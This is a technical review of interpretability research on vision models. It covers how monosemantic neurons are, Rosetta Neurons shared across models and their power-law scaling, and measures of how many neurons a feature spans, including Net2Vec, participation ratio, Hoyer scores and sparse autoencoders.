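People can recognize an arc on different objects, so human tests should treat curve detectors more fairly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 neurons in nine models, including InceptionV1, larger convolutional networks and vision transformers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little, then had to decide which of two new photographs would activate it more.

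When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. This was surprising, because one might expect a larger model to have enough neurons to give more features a neuron of their own.

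The 80% figure measures how often participants chose the correct picture, not how many neurons are monosemantic. If the examples include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of either, so a polysemantic neuron can get a perfect score. A monosemantic neuron could score badly if its feature is a subtle texture people tend to overlook. The two new photographs also came from the extremes of the neuron's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones, accuracy dropped sharply. So people can often tell what activates a neuron most strongly, but they understand much less about its behavior over the rest of its range.

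### Neurons that recur in separate models

Dravid and colleagues looked for pure neurons indirectly, by finding neurons that behave alike in separately trained models, which they named Rosetta Neurons in 2023. A neuron dominated by one feature should have a close match in another model that learned the same feature. A match is less likely for a neuron that mixes many minor features, because other models will probably mix them differently.

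The vision models in the 2026 study are transformers. Each layer contains a small network that processes every image patch with the same weights, and a neuron is one unit in the middle of that network. As in InceptionV1, it has an activation at every position. To match the neurons of two models, Dravid and colleagues did the following:

1. *Generate images.* An image generator produced 50,000 pictures spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, while the researchers recorded its activations.
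2. *Run the second model.* They gave the same pictures to a model from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 or Pixio family and resized the grids of activations so that positions lined up.
3. *Compare all pairs.* For each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other, they calculated how strongly the activations correlated over all positions in all pictures.
4. *Keep mutual best matches.* A pair counted only if each neuron was the other's closest match.

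They repeated this with models of increasing size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. The number of Rosetta Neurons, $|\mathcal R|$, fitted a power law very closely:

$$|\mathcal R|=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Going from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons multiplies the size by 15 and the number of shared neurons by only about 4 to 7. Their share of all neurons therefore falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was.

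The matching procedure doesn't produce this trend by itself, since untrained networks had very few matches and the number didn't grow systematically with size. Using generated pictures instead of real photographs doesn't seem to matter much either. For one pair of models, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and the two sets of matched neurons overlapped substantially. DINOv3 didn't follow the trend, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training puts extra constraints on its intermediate representations.

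To test whether shared neurons are more likely to be monosemantic, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where it responded. For each model, they tested five sets of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of Rosetta Neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share among other neurons fell. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

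The verdicts depend on GPT-5.4's judgment, so Dravid and colleagues tested whether it could predict the responses of randomly chosen OpenCLIP neurons. GPT-5.4 saw the 20 images that most activated a neuron, then had to pick which five of ten new images also activated it strongly. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that its descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but not that it can tell one feature from two, since a description such as "cats or cars" would also predict the right images.

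Two choices in the procedure probably affect the absolute numbers. The prompt allowed GPT-5.4 to count a neuron as monosemantic if it consistently responded to something as general as "curved edges" or "glossy surfaces", which makes that label more likely. The researchers also ranked images by the neuron's average activation over the whole picture, which favors textures that fill the frame over small details. Both choices apply equally to Rosetta Neurons and other neurons, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either percentage. Dravid and colleagues also recommend reading the results as relative trends.

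Their explanation extends the theory that networks give important features more space. They assume that the importance of the feature with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which compares the feature's signal with the interference in the neuron that represents it best. The network has a limited total of isolation to distribute, proportional to its number of neurons, and each further improvement to a feature helps less than the last. The best distribution is then

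$$s_r=\max\left(0,\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the rank beyond which features get no isolation at all. For example, if $\beta=2$ and $r_0=10$, the fifth feature has a score of 3. With about four times as many neurons, $r_0$ doubles to 20 and the fifth feature's score rises to 15. Most of the additional capacity goes into cleaning up features that were already fairly clean, so the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the network, in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$ for $N$ neurons.

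The observed exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody measured the importance of the features separately, so the theory can fit any exponent below 1. The theory also predicts that shared neurons become purer while the rest become more mixed. This prediction is a better test, and the GPT-5.4 verdicts match it.

A Rosetta Neuron isn't necessarily monosemantic, because two models could mix the same features in the same way. A monosemantic neuron could also have no match because the other model didn't learn its feature. The falling share of Rosetta Neurons therefore doesn't measure how many neurons are monosemantic. To estimate that, we need the monosemantic share of both Rosetta Neurons and other neurons, weighted by the size of each group. As an invented example, suppose Rosetta Neurons fall from 10% to 4% of a model's neurons as it grows. Suppose also that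 the monosemantic share rises from 60% to 80% among Rosetta Neurons but falls from 30% to 20% among the others. The monosemantic share of all neurons would then fall from 33% to about 22%.

This could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale. They chose neurons at random, so their average would mostly reflect neurons without a close match in other models. We can't use either study to confirm the other, though, because they used mostly different models, and predicting a neuron's response is a different task from judging whether it has one feature. Because the tasks differ, we also can't put the 80% accuracy in the human test, the polysemanticity index and GPT-5.4's verdicts on one scale. It makes more sense to compare groups within a study, such as larger and smaller models evaluated by the same judge.

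### Whether early layers are purer

In InceptionV1, the layers up to mixed3b look less polysemantic than later ones. The hand classification found recognizable families there, and individual studies of some families support it. Some neurons in mixed3a respond to a boundary between fine detail and smooth texture. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that images optimized to activate these neurons always showed this contrast, even when the optimization included a term that favored different patterns. As with curve neurons, this makes a strong second feature unlikely but can't exclude a weak one. Bozoukov describes superposition as apparently prevalent in the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e, and the best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, is in mixed4e.

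Gupta and Kumar report a similar trend in ResNet-50. The median index in layer4 was higher than the index of three quarters of the neurons in layer3. However, the index gives higher scores to groups that match class labels and have clear names, and deeper layers respond more to whole objects. A neuron in layer3 that mixed two unrelated textures could get a low score because neither texture belongs to a particular class. The trend may therefore arise because mixed features are easier to name in deeper layers, not because they are more common there.

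Dravid and colleagues found no consistent pattern in transformers. Rosetta Neurons were concentrated in the early layers of one OpenCLIP model, but their distribution varied with model size. Rosetta Neurons are only a rough guide to purity, so a trend may still exist, but these results give us no reason to assume that the pattern in InceptionV1 applies to newer models.

Early layers may also look purer than they are because their features are simpler. A neuron in mixed3b receives input from an area of at most 91 by 91 pixels, so it can hardly respond to whole cats and cars. We are also more likely to accept "curve" or "texture" as one feature than a mixture of two objects. Even so, mixed3b contains double curve neurons and neuron 376, which responds to both boundaries and fur. The ten curve neurons are among the purest that researchers have studied closely, and they aren't a representative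 sample even of their own layer.

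## How many neurons one feature is spread over

Even in a network full of polysemantic neurons, each feature could be represented by just one or two neurons. To measure how widely features are spread, researchers have to start from a feature and count the neurons that represent it. No study has done this for a representative sample of the features in a vision model. The partial evidence suggests one or two neurons for a curve at one orientation in InceptionV1, about 8 to 50 for most labeled concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and probably dozens to hundreds for features in the output of DINOv2. These numbers come from different measures, and some include neurons that would not count under a stricter definition.

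### Three measures and what they miss

One measure of this spread is the number of neurons a linear readout needs. A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, trained to tell whether a feature is present. Researchers train one readout on all the neurons in a layer and others on smaller sets, then look for the smallest set that matches the best accuracy.

Counting the neurons that a readout uses can include neurons that the feature doesn't excite. Suppose a curve excites only neuron A, with activations of (1, 0), while a car front excites both A and B, with activations of (1, 1). The readout A − B gives 1 for the curve and 0 for the car front. It uses two neurons, but B only cancels the response to the car front. A readout can also use neurons that respond to things that often occur with the feature. For example, a readout for pillows can use a neuron that responds to beds.

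Another measure is the gain, which is the score of the best combination divided by the score of the best single neuron. It shows whether one neuron is enough, but not how many are needed. It also exaggerates improvements when the best single neuron scores low. An increase from 0.01 to 0.05 is a fivefold gain, while the much larger increase from 0.2 to 0.6 is only a threefold gain.

The participation ratio starts from the feature's direction. If the direction has weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the ratio is

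$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

For weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the squares add to 1 and the fourth powers to 0.4624, so the ratio is 1/0.4624, or about 2.2 neurons. Four equal weights give 4, and a single nonzero weight gives 1.

The participation ratio gives little weight to a long tail of small contributions. If one neuron has a weight of 0.9 and another 190 have weights of about 0.03 each, the ratio is only 1.5, even though the small weights supply 19% of the total squared weight. The ratio also ignores how active the neurons are, so it can understate the importance of a neuron with a small weight but very large activations. Finally, it depends on which direction is measured. In the example with the car front, the pattern the curve produces is (1, 0), with a ratio of 1, but the readout that detects it is (1, −1), with a ratio of 2.

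### Labeled concepts in Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made the most detailed count in *Net2Vec*. They applied the first two measures mainly to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the labeled concepts in the Broden dataset from *Network Dissection*. They gave the network two tasks for each concept.

In segmentation, the task was to mark the pixels that belong to the concept. As in *Network Dissection*, each neuron marked the positions where its activation exceeded a threshold $T_k$ that it passes only 0.5% of the time. Fong and Vedaldi picked the neuron with the highest IoU on training images and scored it on other images. For the combined version, they trained a weight $w_k$ for every neuron in the layer and marked the positions where

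$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k>T_k]>0$$

Here $A_k$ is the neuron's activation, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They did this for the 682 concepts with pixel labels, which exclude scenes and textures.

The classification task was to tell whether an image contained a given concept anywhere, for each of 1,189 concepts. The readout used each neuron's average activation over the image, without a threshold, and a learned bias. Half of the test images contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

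One way to count the neurons a feature is spread over is to train a readout on the whole layer, keep only the neurons with the largest absolute weights, and train new weights for those. The selection method comes from *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014). That paper looked for "grandmother cells" in AlexNet, which are neurons that respond to every example of one object class and nothing else. It found a few, but most classes depended on several neurons together.

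In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, segmentation worked best with 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. Classification leveled off at around 15 neurons for scenes and by about 50 for most other kinds of concept, and materials needed many more than scenes. Later research has adopted some of these numbers; for example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-neuron version as a baseline for objects.

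The counts could be too high, because keeping the neurons with the largest weights doesn't guarantee the best set of that size. A different set of 10 might do as well as the chosen 16. The count of 8 for materials and parts could also be too low. Segmentation of these got worse when the readout had more than 8 neurons, but a larger readout can always give the extra neurons zero weight, so this must be a failure of training. Fong and Vedaldi also attribute it to unstable learning.

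They also compared all the neurons in each layer with the best single neuron. The combination did at least as well for most concepts:

| AlexNet layer | Share of concepts in segmentation | Share of concepts in classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The exceptions in segmentation were mostly concepts with few training images, or very small objects, which are hard to mark on the coarse grids of deeper layers. The falling numbers for segmentation therefore may not mean that deeper layers store more concepts on single neurons. Classification shows no such decline. In conv5, the combined classifier failed to beat the best neuron for 133 concepts, and all but one of these had fewer than 100 training images.

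But these percentages don't show much about spread. A combination can copy the best single neuron by setting the other weights to zero, so with enough data it should hardly ever do worse. The size of the gain is more informative. In segmentation, combining neurons multiplied the average score by two to four in networks trained on labels, and by five to six in five AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as tracking objects or predicting sounds. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that the networks trained without labels distribute the concepts more widely. That may be right, but a network that represents the concepts poorly would also have a low single-neuron score, which makes a large factor easier to reach.

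The threshold also favors combinations in segmentation. Suppose dogs cover 1.5% of all positions in the dataset. A neuron that marks only 0.5% of positions can't score above 0.33, even if every mark is on a dog, while three such neurons could together cover every dog. Part of the gain from combining neurons could come from lifting this limit. The limit may also help explain why the best neuron for dogs marked nothing on many pictures of dogs. Classification has no threshold, so its counts are better evidence of how many neurons a feature is spread over, although the readout can use context more easily in classification. The classification weights for "wheel" were most similar to those for "headlight", whereas the segmentation weights for "wheel" were most similar to those for "bicycle".

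*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) provides independent evidence that single neurons in AlexNet make poor object detectors. The most selective neurons missed many examples of the object they were most selective for, responded to many other things, or both. Some popular measures hide this. For example, a neuron whose strongest responses are all to cats can have high precision and still miss most cats.

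### Spread, redundancy and features with several dimensions

A readout might improve with more neurons even if those neurons are redundant. Suppose four neurons carry the same curve signal, each with the same amount of independent noise. Averaging them halves the noise, so the best readout uses all four equally and has a participation ratio of 4, even though any one of them would be enough to detect a clear curve.

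A feature, such as orientation, can also have several dimensions. Different neurons can cover different orientations, so a readout for all of them needs many neurons, even if each orientation has its own neuron. Fel and colleagues found that blocks in DINOv3 use two to four dimensions on average, which is not a count of neurons.

| Situation | How well the best single neuron does | Effect of removing one neuron |
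|---|---|---|
| Spread: only the combination is specific to the feature | Poorly | The readout confuses the feature with others |
| Redundancy: every neuron carries the same signal | Almost as well as all of them | Small |
| Several dimensions: each neuron covers some values | Well for some values, badly for others | The readout loses some values |

Net2Vec found that for about 80% of the concepts in each of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, the neurons that best segmented a concept on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. The combinations therefore seem to consist largely of neurons that each detect the concept to some extent. Net2Vec's counts don't show whether those neurons are redundant, such as when they all respond to the same part of a dog, or respond to different parts, such as heads and legs.

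If the 16 neurons for "dog" respond to different parts of a dog, "dog" may be several features with one or two neurons each, rather than one feature spread over 16. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread calls such a representation compositional, because independent features together describe the object. Fong and Vedaldi chose their concepts from human labels, so they measured how many neurons help to identify things that people have names for. The network's own features could be smaller and use fewer neurons.

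One could test for redundancy by removing the 16 neurons selected for "dog" and training a new readout on the other 240. If the new readout worked almost as well, the layer would contain at least two copies of much of the information, and 16 would overstate how many neurons the concept needs. If it failed, the 16 neurons would carry information that the rest of the layer lacks, though some of them could still duplicate each other.

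### How closely learned features line up with neurons

SAEs and similar methods avoid human labels by learning the features from activations. Researchers can then look at the weights of each learned direction. One common score, which Hoyer proposed in 2004, is

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\sum_i|w_i|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer. It is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0 if every neuron has the same absolute weight. Unlike the participation ratio, it depends on the size of the layer. The direction with weights 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a Hoyer score of 0.2 in a layer of four neurons, but 0.97 in a layer of 768 where the other weights are zero. Its participation ratio is 2.2 in both.

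Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used this score on two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They learned directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which rebuilds the activations from a few directions without allowing negative weights. ResNet50's directions were less aligned with single neurons than VGG16's.

They also tested whether people found the directions easier to understand than neurons. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. In three experiments with 481 participants, people saw images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and chose which of two new images matched them. They did consistently better with directions, and the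 advantage was greater in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the comparison used directions, so comparing the models by neurons alone would have penalized ResNet50 for spreading its features across neurons.

This is good evidence that combinations of neurons can represent clearer visual patterns than single neurons do, but weaker evidence about how many neurons each feature uses. If only ten directions describe an entire layer, each will tend to combine several things that occur in the same images. A larger set of directions might separate them into features that use fewer neurons.

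Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of features in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 directions on the 768 numbers that the image encoder DINOv2 outputs for each image patch. With eight directions active per patch, the SAE explained more than 88% of the variation in those numbers. The directions' Hoyer scores were far below 1, the score of a direction that uses only one of the 768 numbers, and only slightly above the roughly 0.2 expected of random directions.

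A random direction with normally distributed weights has a participation ratio of about $n/3$, which is 256 for DINOv2. If a tenth of a direction's squared weight is on one neuron and the rest is random, the participation ratio falls to about 76, but the Hoyer score rises by only 0.03. A typical DINOv2 feature, whose Hoyer score is slightly above random, could therefore use dozens of neurons or hundreds. The scores do show that most of these directions are not close to single neurons.

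The design of this SAE may also favor directions that involve many coordinates. To make the features more stable between training runs, the researchers built each direction as a weighted average of real activations. If most real activations involve many of the 768 coordinates, the averages will tend to as well. There is also less reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates of DINOv2's output than with neurons that have a ReLU, because no activation function acts on each output coordinate separately. The Rosetta Neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched across models are inside the transformer's layers, directly after an activation function that does act on each neuron separately, so the result for DINOv2's output might not apply to them.

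A direction can also look distributed because the SAE learned it badly. If it stayed close to its random starting point, it would have a low Hoyer score whether or not the network used it. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on the image-text model CLIP with random ones and looked at the images that activated rare features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs wasn't always sharp. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that SAE features on CLIP and SigLIP score higher for monosemanticity than the original neurons. These scores measure how pure a feature is, so they don't show how many neurons it uses.

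### Features that cross branches and layers

A coarser measure of spread is how a feature's weight is divided among InceptionV1's parallel branches. Gorton's main experiment on mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch (96 of the layer's 480 neurons), on the assumption that each feature stays within one branch. In an appendix to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton tested this assumption by training an SAE on the whole layer, and found it was wrong. The feature most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there, others had almost none, and many seemed to cross branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated.

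In preliminary experiments on later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, close to the output, a small fraction of features were very concentrated on the 5×5 branch, and most were more spread out. Gorton concluded that the features from the original experiment remain valid, but that an SAE trained on a single branch misses features that combine several branches.

In 2025, Bozoukov extended this to mixed4a through mixed4e, using TopK SAEs with 32 active features. One animal feature in mixed4c had around 40% of its weight on the 5×5 branch, and features for animal parts in mixed4d mostly had between 40% and 60%. Bozoukov describes these features as specialized in that branch.

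Whether 40% is a large share depends on how we add up the weights. The 5×5 branch of mixed4c has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If we add up absolute weights, a random direction would have 12.5% of its total on that branch, so 40% would be a strong concentration. But both papers describe the share as a fraction of the norm, which usually means the square root of the summed squares. By that measure, a random direction would have about 35% of its norm on the branch, so 40% would be only slightly more than chance. For mixed3b, a random direction would have about 45%, well below the 80% of the most concentrated features. By either measure, a feature with 40% on one branch also relies heavily on neurons in the others.

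Bozoukov also reports that similar features appear in the same branch of successive layers, and calls this evidence of "cross layer superposition". The examples include the circuit from left- and right-facing animals to animal faces and dog legs, and two-dimensional maps in which the features of mixed4b and mixed4c form similar rings. These results also fit a simpler explanation, that each layer computes its own features from those of the previous one and similar features are useful in neighboring layers. Showing that one feature is distributed across layers would require evidence that its value can't be read from either layer alone. The paper can't show this because its SAEs were trained on one layer at a time and it gives examples instead of counts. A crosscoder trained on several layers together would be a better test.

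### The spread of a curve

Net2Vec can't tell us how many neurons a curve feature uses, because Broden has no labels for curves. We can estimate it from the tuning curves, however. Suppose the ten curve neurons are evenly spaced and have Gaussian tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20°, the width that roughly matched the measured responses to curves. We can apply the participation ratio to their activations:

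| Orientation of the curve | Largest activations | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At one neuron's preferred orientation | 1, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Halfway between two neurons | 0.67, 0.67, 0.03, 0.03 | 2.0 |

So a curve at one orientation would be spread over between one and two of the ten neurons. The real neurons are less evenly spaced, and this estimate is least reliable in the gaps between them. A feature in a shallow gap could be spread over just the two neighboring neurons, but one that peaks in the middle of a deep gap needs at least one more.

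If we treat the whole loop of orientations as the feature, all ten neurons take part, but their responses overlap, so they provide fewer than ten independent dimensions. To estimate how many, we can apply the same formula to the variation along each dimension, assuming that each harmonic divides its share equally between two dimensions at right angles to all the others. With the shares that Fel and colleagues measured, this gives about seven effective dimensions for the raw response to curves and about five for the contribution of their curve block.

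Both estimates leave out neurons beyond the ten. In Gorton's whole-layer SAE, if the norm is the square root of the summed squares, even a feature with 80% of its norm on the 5×5 branch has 36% of its squared weight in other branches. Its participation ratio must then be at least 1.9, counting only positive weights as Gorton did. If the 80% refers to absolute weights, the ratio could be barely above 1, because one neuron might have all the weight on the branch while the other 20% is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons. The actual ratios could be much higher in either case, because a branch's share of the weight doesn't show how many of its 96 neurons a feature uses. Calculating the participation ratio of each curve feature from the SAE's weights would show how widely that SAE spreads them, and repeating this for the layer's other features would give a first survey of mixed3b.
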